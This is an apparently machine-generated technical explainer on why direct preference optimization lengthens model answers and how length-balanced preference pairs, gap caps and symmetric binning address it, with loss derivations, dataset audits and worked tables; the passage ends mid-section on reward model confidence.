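# Length-balanced preference pairs and length-instruction training for DPO

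## Why DPO makes answers longer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model to give answers closer to what people, or an automatic judge standing in for them, prefer. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text and then to follow instructions. The model trains on preference pairs, each of which has a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a reward model to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO learns directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model.

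Models trained with DPO tend to write longer answers than they did before. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO increased the average answer of Tulu2-13B, an open instruction-following model, from 262 tokens (words or pieces of words that a model emits one at a time) to 372. *BA-DPO* (2026) measured answers 96 tokens longer than the starting model's for a model with half a billion parameters, and 68 tokens longer for one with eight billion. DPO doesn't always have this effect. Llama3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through several rounds of preference training, averaged 421 tokens before Lu and colleagues applied DPO and 422 after.

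Developers can address the extra length by changing either the DPO loss or the preference pairs. How well changing the pairs should work depends on where the extra length comes from, and there are two possible sources. Chosen answers in the data are usually longer than rejected ones, so a model that learns from the labels learns length along with quality. The loss also sums a score over tokens, so length can affect training even when the labels don't favor longer answers.

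### The loss and the implicit reward

DPO starts from two copies of the same model. One copy, the reference model, stays frozen while training changes the other. For any prompt x and answer y, the implicit reward is a constant β times the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the trained model gives the answer, divided by the probability that the reference model gives it. A language model produces an answer one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

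$$r(x,y)=\beta\,(\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots+\ell_T),\qquad \ell_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the contribution of token number t, given the tokens before it, π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, and T is the number of tokens in the answer. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how closely training keeps the model to the reference. The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.

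The margin Δ of a pair is the reward of the chosen answer (y<sub>w</sub>) minus the reward of the rejected one (y<sub>l</sub>). The loss is small when the margin is large and positive:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs. At the first step the two copies are identical, so every reward is zero and every pair has a loss of about 0.69, regardless of the lengths of its answers. Any effect of length on the loss therefore develops during training.

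How much one pair moves the model follows from the gradient:

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term points the update toward a higher probability for the chosen answer and a lower one for the rejected answer. The factor σ(−Δ) is a weight between 0 and 1, and it is largest for pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. It also equals 1 − e<sup>−L</sup>, where L is the pair's loss, so a pair with a larger loss always has a larger weight.

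### Longer winners in the data

If chosen answers are systematically longer than rejected ones, the bracket in the gradient keeps raising the probability of long texts and lowering that of short ones. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of the theory, gives this as the reason DPO encourages verbosity. Both human annotators and automatic judges produce labels with this pattern. Some of the pattern is legitimate, because fuller answers are often better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that surface features like length carry partial information about quality. DPO cannot separate the legitimate part of the pattern from the rest.

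*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) comes close to isolating the effect of the labels. It compares two DPO runs, one with labels from GPT-4o acting as judge and one with labels from a crude rule based on the size of the model behind each answer. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels gave answers about 200 characters longer on average. The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o tends to prefer longer answers when it judges, which is likely, though the two sets of labels will have differed in other ways too.

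The difference came to light because the model with the longer answers scored poorly on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test that corrects for length. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the tested model gave the better answer. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that the uncorrected win rate was easy to inflate. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its own win rate from 50.0% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise cut it to 22.9%.

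To compute their length-controlled (LC) win rate, they first fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate, which estimates how the model would fare if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With that correction, the same two requests moved the score only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The model ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models (the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98).

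An LC win rate measures the quality of answers and doesn't show how long they are. Under DPO, Tulu2-13B's LC win rate rose from 9.99% to 15.02% while its answers grew by 110 tokens, so the average length has to be reported with the win rate.

The length imbalance in the labels seems too small to explain all of the growth in answer length. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a dialogue dataset and a summary dataset. Chosen answers were on average only about 5% longer than rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in the summary data, yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. On the dialogue data, most of the growth came within the first tenth of one pass through the pairs. The labels could still explain this, because the loss keeps falling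 as the margin widens and length may be the easiest feature to widen it with. But such large growth from a small imbalance is a reason to examine the formula as well.

### How length enters the sum

The implicit reward is a sum over an answer's tokens. If training has shifted every token's probability by a similar factor, a longer answer has a reward further from zero simply because it has more tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026) replaces the sum with a per-token mean, on the grounds that the margin otherwise reflects length as well as quality.

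If the logarithm of the probability ratio (the log-ratio) is 0.02 on every token of both answers, the model has become slightly more likely to write either one, regardless of which is better. With β = 0.1, a 300-token answer then has a reward of 0.1 × 300 × 0.02 = 0.6, and a 100-token answer has a reward of 0.2. The margin Δ is +0.4 if the label favours the long answer and −0.4 if it favours the short one, so the weight σ(−Δ) is about 0.40 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. If the log-ratio is −0.02 on every token, both rewards are negative and the weights swap.

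| Log-ratio per token | Chosen answer | Reward of chosen | Reward of rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | 300 tokens | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| +0.02 | 100 tokens | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| −0.02 | 300 tokens | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| −0.02 | 100 tokens | −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.4 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The example is deliberately crude, and a slightly more general version shows which part of it matters. Let the log-ratio average m + d per token on the chosen answer and m − d on the rejected one. Then m is the drift that the two answers share, and d is what the model has learned about the difference between them. With T<sub>w</sub> and T<sub>l</sub> for the two lengths, the margin becomes

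$$\Delta=\beta\,\big[\,m\,(T_w-T_l)+d\,(T_w+T_l)\,\big]$$

The length gap, T<sub>w</sub> − T<sub>l</sub>, multiplies only the shared drift. If the drift were zero and the model had learned to separate the answers by ±0.02 per token, the margin in the example would be 0.8 whichever answer was longer.

Real log-ratios are also uneven. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three instruction-tuned models with their DPO versions and found that the next-token probabilities differed most near the beginning of an answer and progressively less further on. A 300-token answer will therefore usually have less than three times the reward of a 100-token one.

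### Which pairs dominate the training?

Two explanations of the token sum's effect appear to contradict each other. Lu and colleagues argue that a pair with a longer chosen answer gets an overestimated reward, so it contributes more to the gradient and teaches the model to be verbose. Shao and colleagues plotted the loss of 1,000 random pairs during DPO training against each pair's length gap. Losses were large for pairs with a longer chosen answer and small for pairs with a shorter one. Shao and colleagues also conclude that pairs with a longer chosen answer dominate the training.

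The conclusions agree, but the reasons cannot both describe the same pairs at the same moment. An overestimated margin means a small loss.

Each observation matches one half of the table. When the shared drift is positive, longer chosen answers get inflated margins, as Lu and colleagues hold, but these pairs have the smaller weight in the gradient, 0.40. When the drift is negative, pairs with longer chosen answers have margins that are too low, and they have the larger loss and the larger weight, as Shao and colleagues observed. Lu and colleagues mistakenly treat Δ itself as the weight on the update, although their paper's appendix derives the weight as βσ(−Δ), which falls as Δ rises. They also correctly note that a long chosen answer brings more token terms into the bracket of the gradient, but a long rejected answer brings just as many, with the opposite sign.

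The sign of the drift therefore matters, and there are reasons to expect it to be negative on the training pairs. On text that the reference model wrote, the average log-ratio cannot be positive, because probabilities sum to one and a model that has moved away from the reference gives that text a lower log-probability on average than the reference does. This applies only loosely to the usual datasets, where other models wrote most of the answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also suggests a negative drift, since it describes DPO as lowering the likelihood of rejected answers faster than it raises that of chosen ones. A negative drift would produce the pattern of losses that Shao and colleagues plotted. Logging the average log-ratio during a run would show whether the drift is negative.

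Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, but their argument looks weaker. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find that the derivative is larger for the less probable answer. This is usually the longer one, because every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. They infer that DPO raises the probability of long chosen answers and neglects short ones. Their algebra is right, but training adjusts the model's parameters, and the chain rule then multiplies each derivative by that answer's probability. This cancels the imbalance, so both answers in a pair have the same weight, βσ(−Δ).

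On answers that the trained model writes itself, by contrast, the average log-ratio cannot be negative, and the implicit reward tends to grow with every token. Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training pairs, but that length explained 30–46% of its variance on the trained models' own answers. They read this as a sign that the reward goes wrong outside the range of its training data. They may be right, but part of the correlation would appear in any model that had moved away from its reference.

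### Splitting UltraFeedback by length

Lu and colleagues also tested the role of the length gap experimentally. They drew two subsets of 27,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 61,000 preference pairs on general instructions, selecting pairs only by length. The chosen answer is always the longer one in UltraFeedback-long and the shorter one in UltraFeedback-short. They trained Tulu2-13B with DPO on each subset and on the full set, and tracked the implicit reward on a common test set.

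When the model was trained on UltraFeedback-long, the reward followed much the same course as with the full set, which is consistent with the chosen answer usually being the longer one in the full set. When it was trained on UltraFeedback-short, the reward collapsed. The model's average over five accuracy benchmarks rose from 49.69 before DPO to 50.99 with UltraFeedback-long and 51.97 with the full set, but fell to 40.59 with UltraFeedback-short. Most of that fall came from IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions, where the score dropped from 37.17 to 6.00. Some IFEval instructions set a minimum number of words, so answers that had become too short may account for part of the drop.

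Length still predicts the winner in UltraFeedback-short, because the shorter answer wins every pair. A model that learned to pick the shorter answer would do badly on test pairs where the longer answer mostly wins, even if the loss had no length effect of its own. The pairs may also differ in content, since an answer that loses despite being longer could be unusually poor. Lu and colleagues instead interpret the subset as removing length as a distinguishing feature, and they attribute DPO's failure to learn from content to the token sum underestimating the rewards. The experiment shows that the direction of the length gap can determine whether a DPO run succeeds, but it doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the token sum. Separating them would require a third subset of the same size in which the longer answer wins half the time.

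### What balancing the pairs would change

In length-balanced preference pairs, the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one about as often as it is shorter, and by about as much. The label then doesn't depend on length, so learning to prefer longer answers doesn't help a model fit the training pairs.

Balancing the data by length does not remove the effect of the token sum within each pair. The two pairs in the table with a log-ratio of −0.02 are balanced, since the chosen answer is longer in one and shorter in the other. Yet the update raises the long chosen answer with a weight of 0.60 and lowers the long rejected answer with a weight of only 0.40, so its net effect favours long answers. With a log-ratio of +0.02, it favours short ones. In both cases the update works to cancel the advantage or handicap that the sum has given to length, which may be why Park and colleagues found so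 little correlation on the training pairs. But if something else in DPO keeps the drift negative, the correction never finishes, and balanced data keep pushing towards longer answers.

Pairs of equally long answers avoid this, because a length gap of zero removes the drift from the margin. Matching lengths within each pair is a stricter condition than balancing them across a dataset, and it is harder to meet with existing answers. Neither condition controls how the model behaves at lengths beyond those in the data. Park and colleagues' models wrote answers far longer than most of those in the training pairs, and at such lengths the data contain few examples of a long answer losing.

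## Measuring the length imbalance in a preference dataset

A developer can measure the length imbalance of a preference dataset before training, from the answers and labels alone. The audit starts by counting the length of both answers in every pair. The developer then computes:

- the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer, shorter or equally long
- the mean and median length gap (chosen minus rejected)
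- the length ratio (chosen divided by rejected), averaged as a logarithm so that "twice as long" and "half as long" cancel
- the length-heuristic accuracy, which is the share of pairs that always picking the longer answer would label correctly
- the same figures for each task and each source of answers

These measures can give different results. Suppose the chosen answer is 20 words longer in nine pairs out of ten and 180 words shorter in the tenth. The mean gap is zero, but the median gap is +20 words and the length-heuristic accuracy is 90%.

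Length-heuristic accuracy is probably the most useful single figure, because it measures how well a model could fit the labels from length alone. It equals the share of pairs in which the longer answer wins, but if some pairs are about equal in length, it also depends on how those ties are counted. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a dataset of answers that people wrote and ranked. The chosen answer is longer in 1,894 pairs, shorter in 1,083, and within 10 words of the rejected answer in the remaining 223. The longer answer therefore wins 59.2% of all pairs, or 63.6% if the near-ties are left out. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives ties half credit, which would make the accuracy here 62.7%.

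An accuracy far below 50% is an imbalance too. In Lu and colleagues' UltraFeedback-short, it is 0%.

### Words, characters or tokens

DPO sums its reward over tokens, so token counts from the trained model's tokenizer match the loss best. Word counts suit data with length instructions, which usually state a number of words, and don't change across models. The two measures can give different results for the same pair because code, markup and many languages other than English take more tokens per word than English prose.

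The unit of length may matter little if you only need to know which answer is longer. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) counted both characters and words in Human-155k, a pool of preference pairs. The shorter answer won 40.3% of pairs when length was measured in characters and 40.1% when it was measured in words.

Counting mistakes could do more damage. Some science answers in Human-155k are tagged as user turns, so a script that read only assistant turns would miss them. Training code also caps input length (*BA-DPO* allowed 1,280 tokens for prompt and answer together), so it makes sense to run the audit before and after applying the cap.

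### Figures from public datasets

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) computed length-heuristic accuracy for three datasets. The table lists these results alongside those for the OpenAssistant sample and the preference data for OLMo2-1B, a small model.

| Dataset | Origin of the labels | Longer answer chosen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to general questions) | human annotators | 55.7% | Singhal and colleagues |
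| Stack (technical questions) | upvotes | 59.6% | Singhal and colleagues |
| RLCD (dialogue) | prompts that ask a model for a good or a bad answer | 63.1% | Singhal and colleagues |
| OpenAssistant sample | human rankings | 59.2% | Yuan and colleagues |
| OLMo2-1B preference mix | a language model as judge | 55.3% | Curci and colleagues |

A reward model's scores can depend on length much more than you would expect from these numbers. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each of three datasets and scored sets of eight answers to the same prompt. The correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT had the strongest correlation despite having the weakest imbalance. Its reward model was right on only 61.5% of test pairs, so always picking the longer answer achieves about half of the model's improvement over chance.

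They also sorted the training pairs by how confidently the reward model ranked them. Its confidence stayed near zero on most pairs. When it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, whether its ranking was right or wrong. The model may therefore learn to prefer longer answers from a minority of easy pairs. These experiments used separate reward models, not DPO, but DPO learns from the same kind of pairs and could pick up the same shortcut.

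The longer answer's win rate should also be broken down by the size of the length gap. In MultiPref, where four people judged each of 10,461 comparisons, 58.7% of the judgments (excluding ties) are between answers whose word counts differ by a factor of 1.5 or more. The longer answer wins 73% of those. *BA-DPO* also reports odds at other cut-offs, which correspond to win rates of about 71% for a factor of 1.25 and 74% for a factor of 3. People in this dataset seem to respond to which answer is longer, but hardly at all to how much longer it is. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of models in several languages, the preference for the longer answer instead grew with the gap and then weakened beyond 100 words, possibly because very long answers in those languages contained gibberish.

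The chance baseline for how often the longest answer wins depends on the number of candidates. *PIKA* (2025) used a reward model to choose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The longest answer won 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance, though *PIKA* may be right to conclude that length isn't the dominant factor.

### Gaps that come from the choice of generators

A length imbalance can arise even when no judge prefers long answers. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from the OLMo2-1B mix, generated new answers with two models at a time, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen.

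| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Chosen answer longer | Median gap (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | +723 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7% | +510 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.5% | +524 |
| OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| OLMo2-32B | OLMo2-1B | 43.8% | −8 |
| Original mix of many models, ranked by a judge | | 55.3% | +64 |

The labels here depend only on model size, so the gaps come entirely from how much each model writes. Curci and colleagues derive how well any yes-or-no property of an answer then predicts the label:

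$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert$$

Here p<sub>c</sub> is the share of the chosen model's answers that have the property, and p<sub>r</sub> is the share for the rejected model. If 70% of the chosen model's answers and 30% of the rejected model's are longer than 300 words, that property alone predicts the label with 70% accuracy. Generating more pairs with the same two models doesn't help, because the new pairs will have the same imbalance. Drawing answers from many models reduces the imbalance, since the wordier model is no longer always the chosen one, but some will remain if better models also tend to write longer answers.

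The near-even OLMo2 pairs still produced worse DPO models than the original mix, which Curci and colleagues attribute to differences in style.

### Imbalances that average out

A dataset can have a mean length gap near zero even when some groups within it have a clear gap. In the data for *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers are on average only 2.87 words longer than rejected ones. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) also found an average gap close to zero in pairs based on different personas' tastes. For the "AI professor" personas, however, the chosen answers were clearly longer, perhaps because the model that simulated them portrayed professors as liking detail.

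In an extreme case, the chosen answer is 100 words longer in every mathematics pair and 100 words shorter in every chat pair. With equal numbers of each, the mean gap is zero and the overall length-heuristic accuracy is 50%, yet length predicts every label once the domain is known. Because the prompt is part of the model's input, the model can learn to prefer longer answers in mathematics and shorter ones in chat. Curci and colleagues prove more generally that opposite length biases in different domains can cancel in the total while remaining fully usable within each domain.

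Splitting the audit by task requires task labels. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides them for five common DPO datasets, including UltraFeedback, and assigns each prompt to one of 12 categories. Results for small task groups are noisy. The standard error of a share near 50% is about 0.9 percentage points for 3,200 pairs and 3.5 points for 200.

The audit also needs repeating after any selection step. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* used several methods to estimate how useful each pair is for training and kept the top tenth of Human-155k. Selecting with TracIn, one of these methods, raised the share of pairs won by the shorter answer from 40.3% to 80.6%, compared with 39.9% after random selection.

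### Testing how much of the label length explains

Length-heuristic accuracy leaves open whether the text holds information about the label beyond its length. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, test this with usable information, a measure of how much an input helps a particular kind of model to predict the label. They train one copy of a small language model, T5-base, on the input and a second copy on an empty input, and compare the two on held-out pairs:

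$$I(X\to Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

H(Y) is the average of −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability that the copy without input gives to the correct label, and H(Y|X) is the same average for the copy that sees the input X. For an evenly split two-way label, the result is 1 bit if prediction is perfect and 0.066 bits for a rule that is right 65% of the time.

To isolate length, Zhang and colleagues give the model reduced versions of the input. One contains only the difference in word count. Another removes that difference by repeating the shorter answer until it is as long as the other. A conditional form of the measure then measures how much information the full text adds when the model already has one of these versions. They run the full set of tests on SHP, whose labels come from Reddit upvotes, and two of the tests on HH-helpful, where crowdworkers compared a model's answers. Anything above 0.01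 bits counts as information.

| Question | Quantity measured | SHP | HH-helpful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model learn anything from the pair? | information in the full text | 0.117 | not reported | yes |
| Is length informative? | information in the length difference alone | 0.066 | 0.037 | yes |
| Is length sufficient? | what the full text adds to length | 0.069 | 0.079 | no |
| Is length the only source of information? | information left at equal length | 0.031 | not reported | no |
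| Is length necessary? | what the full text adds to equal-length answers | 0.073 | not reported | yes |

In SHP, length alone gives the model more than half as much usable information as the full text. Making the answers equally long removes most of the usable information, though the remaining 0.031 bits may be an overestimate, because a repeated passage shows which answer was originally shorter. "Necessary" here means only that T5-base predicts worse without the length difference, which doesn't establish that people upvoted comments because of their length.

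### When a longer answer deserves to win

A longer answer may win because it says more, and some prompts explicitly ask for detail. *WorldPM* (2025) found that longer replies on StackExchange tend to get more upvotes, and considers this natural because a long reply usually reflects more effort. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method for removing length bias but leaves open whether the true correlation between length and human preference is zero.

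In other cases the extra length seems to add little. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer but not correspondingly better on the qualities that matter for safety. Djuhera and colleagues noticed pairs in a coding dataset where both programs do the same thing and the chosen one just has more commentary, which only some readers will want.

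Preference labels alone cannot show which case applies. *BA-DPO* models each judgment as the difference in true quality between two answers, plus a bias term if one of them is much longer. If we add a constant c to the quality of every longer answer and subtract it from every annotator's bias, the predicted judgments stay the same, so more labels from the same annotators would not help. The labels show how annotators differ from one another, but we cannot use them to separate the bias annotators share from real quality.

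Treating the whole imbalance as error can make a reward model worse. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues in which length balancing made a reward model depend less on length but also lowered its overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, the model's failure rate more than doubled.

### Evidence that would separate the two cases

Length-matched comparisons are the easiest check. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from models trained by reinforcement learning into bins 20 tokens wide, then compared rewards before and after training within each bin. The share of the reward gain that remained was 2% for WebGPT, 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack. In a preference dataset, a developer could test which qualities, such as correctness or coverage of the question, predict the winner among pairs of nearly equal length. If those qualities also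 explain why longer answers win in the other pairs, the imbalance is probably legitimate. This works only if the measure of quality doesn't itself favour length.

Rewriting answers gives more direct evidence because it changes their length while keeping the content roughly fixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had a model expand solutions to school mathematics problems to at least two or three times their length without changing the final answer. A reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, preferred the correct solution over an incorrect one 83.7% of the time when the correct one was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four reward models had the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, preferred the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. An automatic labeller can therefore favour longer or shorter answers, so it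 needs testing before anyone corrects for its bias.

People have to label the rewritten pairs too, since otherwise the test only measures the automatic judge's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measures how often preference models and people disagree on pairs altered to show a single bias. Whether people or automatic judges prefer length more seems to vary. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did, while *PARIKSHA* found that people had a slightly stronger preference for length than the automatic judges.

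Even human labels on new versions can be ambiguous. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares answers generated at different levels of quality, the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, and people picked it 66.9% of the time. Annotators then judged some pairs again with the length order reversed. The paper divides the better answer's original advantage into a part associated with length and a remainder, but states that this doesn't separate length bias from substance. A newly generated longer answer can also contain new points. A cleaner test would pad an answer without adding facts, or shorten it without losing any, and have someone other than the annotators confirm that the content is unchanged. If people still prefer the longer version, length itself is affecting their choice.

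## Filtering and resampling pairs

Once an audit has found a length imbalance, the simplest remedy is to leave the answers as they are and change which pairs the model trains on. There are four common procedures:

- A ratio filter drops every pair in which one answer is more than, say, twice as long as the other.
- A gap cap drops every pair whose answers differ by more than a fixed number of words or tokens, such as 100.
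- Symmetric binning sorts the pairs by length gap and discards some of them until each positive gap occurs as often as the matching negative one.
- Balanced sampling draws a fixed share of the training set from pairs with a longer chosen answer and the rest from pairs with a shorter one.

Ratio filters and gap caps depend only on how much the two lengths differ, not on which answer won. They often give different results for the same pair. Answers of 10 and 30 words fail a twofold ratio filter although they are only 20 words apart, while answers of 700 and 900 words pass it although they are 200 words apart. For DPO, the cap looks like the better choice, because the per-token drift shared by both answers affects the margin in proportion to the gap in tokens. With β = 0.1 and a drift of 0.02 per token, a 100-token cap keeps that part of the margin within ±0.2, whereas a ratio filter sets no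 fixed limit on it.

Symmetric binning takes more steps. In the version that Singhal and colleagues used, the bins are 10 tokens wide:

1. Compute the length gap of every pair.
2. Sort the pairs into bins by gap.
3. Compare each bin with its mirror image, for example gaps of +20 to +29 with gaps of −20 to −29.
4. Discard random pairs from the fuller bin until the two counts match.

The number of pairs left is

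$$N_{\text{kept}}=N_0+2\sum_b \min(n_b^+,\,n_b^-)$$

where N<sub>0</sub> is the number of pairs with equally long answers, and n<sub>b</sub><sup>+</sup> and n<sub>b</sub><sup>−</sup> are the counts in a bin and its mirror image. Leaving ties aside, the method can never keep more than twice the number of pairs in the rarer direction.

### A worked example

Take an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs in which the longer answer wins 65% of the time.

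| Chosen and rejected length (words) | Length gap | All pairs | After a twofold ratio filter | After symmetric binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 and 100 | +200 | 195 | 0 | 105 |
| 100 and 300 | −200 | 105 | 0 | 105 |
| 200 and 150 | +50 | 290 | 290 | 155 |
| 150 and 200 | −50 | 155 | 155 | 155 |
| 170 and 150 | +20 | 165 | 165 | 90 |
| 150 and 170 | −20 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
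| Longer answer chosen | | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| Mean length gap (words) | | +26.3 | +11.8 | 0 |

Both methods discard 300 pairs. The ratio filter removes every pair with a threefold difference. The longer answer won 65% of those pairs, as it did in the rest, so length predicts the winner as well as before. The mean gap falls by more than half, which a developer could mistake for progress towards balance. A cap of 100 words would have the same effect here.

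Symmetric binning discards only pairs that the longer answer won, so that length no longer predicts the label. But 210 pairs with a 200-word gap remain, and summing over tokens can still distort their margins. Applying both methods would deal with both problems and leave 490 pairs.

### Removing twofold differences from SHP

*Data Checklist* tested a ratio filter with DPO. It removed every SHP pair in which one answer was twice as long as the other, which cut the data from 199,000 pairs to 110,000. It then compared DPO versions of Mistral-7B, an open model, trained with and without the filter. Filtering shortened the average answer from 108.8 words to 56.6. Preference accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, fell by 0.11%. Accuracy by implicit reward stayed about the same.

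That is a large effect on length for such a crude filter. It probably affected length more than the ratio filter in the worked example did, because it targeted pairs with large length gaps. Zhang and colleagues found that the longer answer in SHP is more often the preferred one in those pairs. The filter may also have removed many of the longest chosen answers, leaving the model fewer long texts to learn from.

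The accuracy figures measure how well the model ranks Reddit comments that people wrote, so they don't show whether the model's own shorter answers are good. The filter also removed 45% of the data, and a DPO run on fewer pairs may move less far from the reference model and so lengthen its answers less. A run on 110,000 random pairs would separate the effect of having less data from the effect of which pairs the filter keeps. Zhang and colleagues included a similar random control when they tested a different filter on HH-harmless, a dataset about avoiding harmful answers.

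### Capping the gap at 100

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a full training pipeline that caps the length gap between chosen and rejected answers. The developers built pairs either by using a GPT model as judge or by always choosing a large model's answer over a small model's. The chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the other pairs.

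The developers trained a model on each of several datasets with different cutoffs, then picked a final model by weighing benchmark scores against answer length and reading sample answers. They chose a cap of 100 tokens and applied it only to chat and multi-turn conversations, because longer answers had helped with reasoning tasks.

The cap made answers substantially shorter. It also lowered scores on AIME and MATH, two mathematics benchmarks, though the developers almost always preferred the shorter answers in informal comparisons. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the capped model overtook the uncapped one and trained more steadily. The report attributes this to the stage's limit of about 8,000 tokens for the seven-billion-parameter model, since a more concise model can do more within that limit. If so, this benefit depends on the later training and is weak evidence about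 DPO alone.

*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) uses a similar rule. For each prompt, it pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and drops the pair if their lengths differ by more than 100 words. The aim is to maximize the difference in quality while minimizing irrelevant differences. These goals can conflict if the scores favour length, because the best and worst answers will then often differ greatly in length, and the cap will remove the prompt.

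Neither cap guarantees balance, since a pair still passes if its chosen answer is 90 tokens longer than the rejected one. The audit's length-heuristic accuracy shows whether the remaining pairs also need symmetric binning.

### Balancing the data for reward models

Singhal and colleagues ran the fullest test of symmetric binning. They balanced the training data for separate reward models, then used those models in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that trains a language model to earn high rewards. They didn't run DPO on the balanced pairs.

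| Dataset | Reward accuracy, original data | Reward accuracy, balanced data | Correlation of reward with length, original data | Correlation of reward with length, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Balancing lowered reward model accuracy by seven to nine points on every dataset. Some of the drop was probably unavoidable, because length helps predict the preferred answer in imbalanced test pairs and a reward model that ignores length loses that help. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model had learned little else that predicted preferences and was barely better than guessing. On Stack, it still beat chance by about 12 points with almost no correlation with length, so it had learned something else about the answers.

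The PPO results follow the same division. On Stack, the model trained with the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 after standard PPO and 203 before any PPO. A panel of language models simulating human annotators preferred its answers to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing shortened the answers only from 94 tokens to 82, and the win rate against standard PPO was 44%. There is no PPO result for balanced WebGPT data.

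The Stack result needs some caution because Singhal and colleagues stopped all answers at about 256 tokens. Nearly every answer from standard PPO must have reached that limit, and a judge may penalize an unfinished answer. Truncation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the model before PPO also wrote shorter answers but won only 42% of its comparisons with standard PPO.

It is uncertain whether DPO would respond in the same way. Singhal and colleagues did train DPO models on the original pairs, and the average answer grew from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 248 on Stack, and 59 to 68 on RLCD. DPO therefore also lengthened answers on these datasets, though less than PPO did.

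### Why equal counts need not mean equal influence

On RLCD, the reward model still tended to score longer answers higher, although the length gaps in its training data were symmetric. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues measured the model's confidence on each pair in the original data. Confidence is the margin by which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, averaged over the second to fifth passes through the data.

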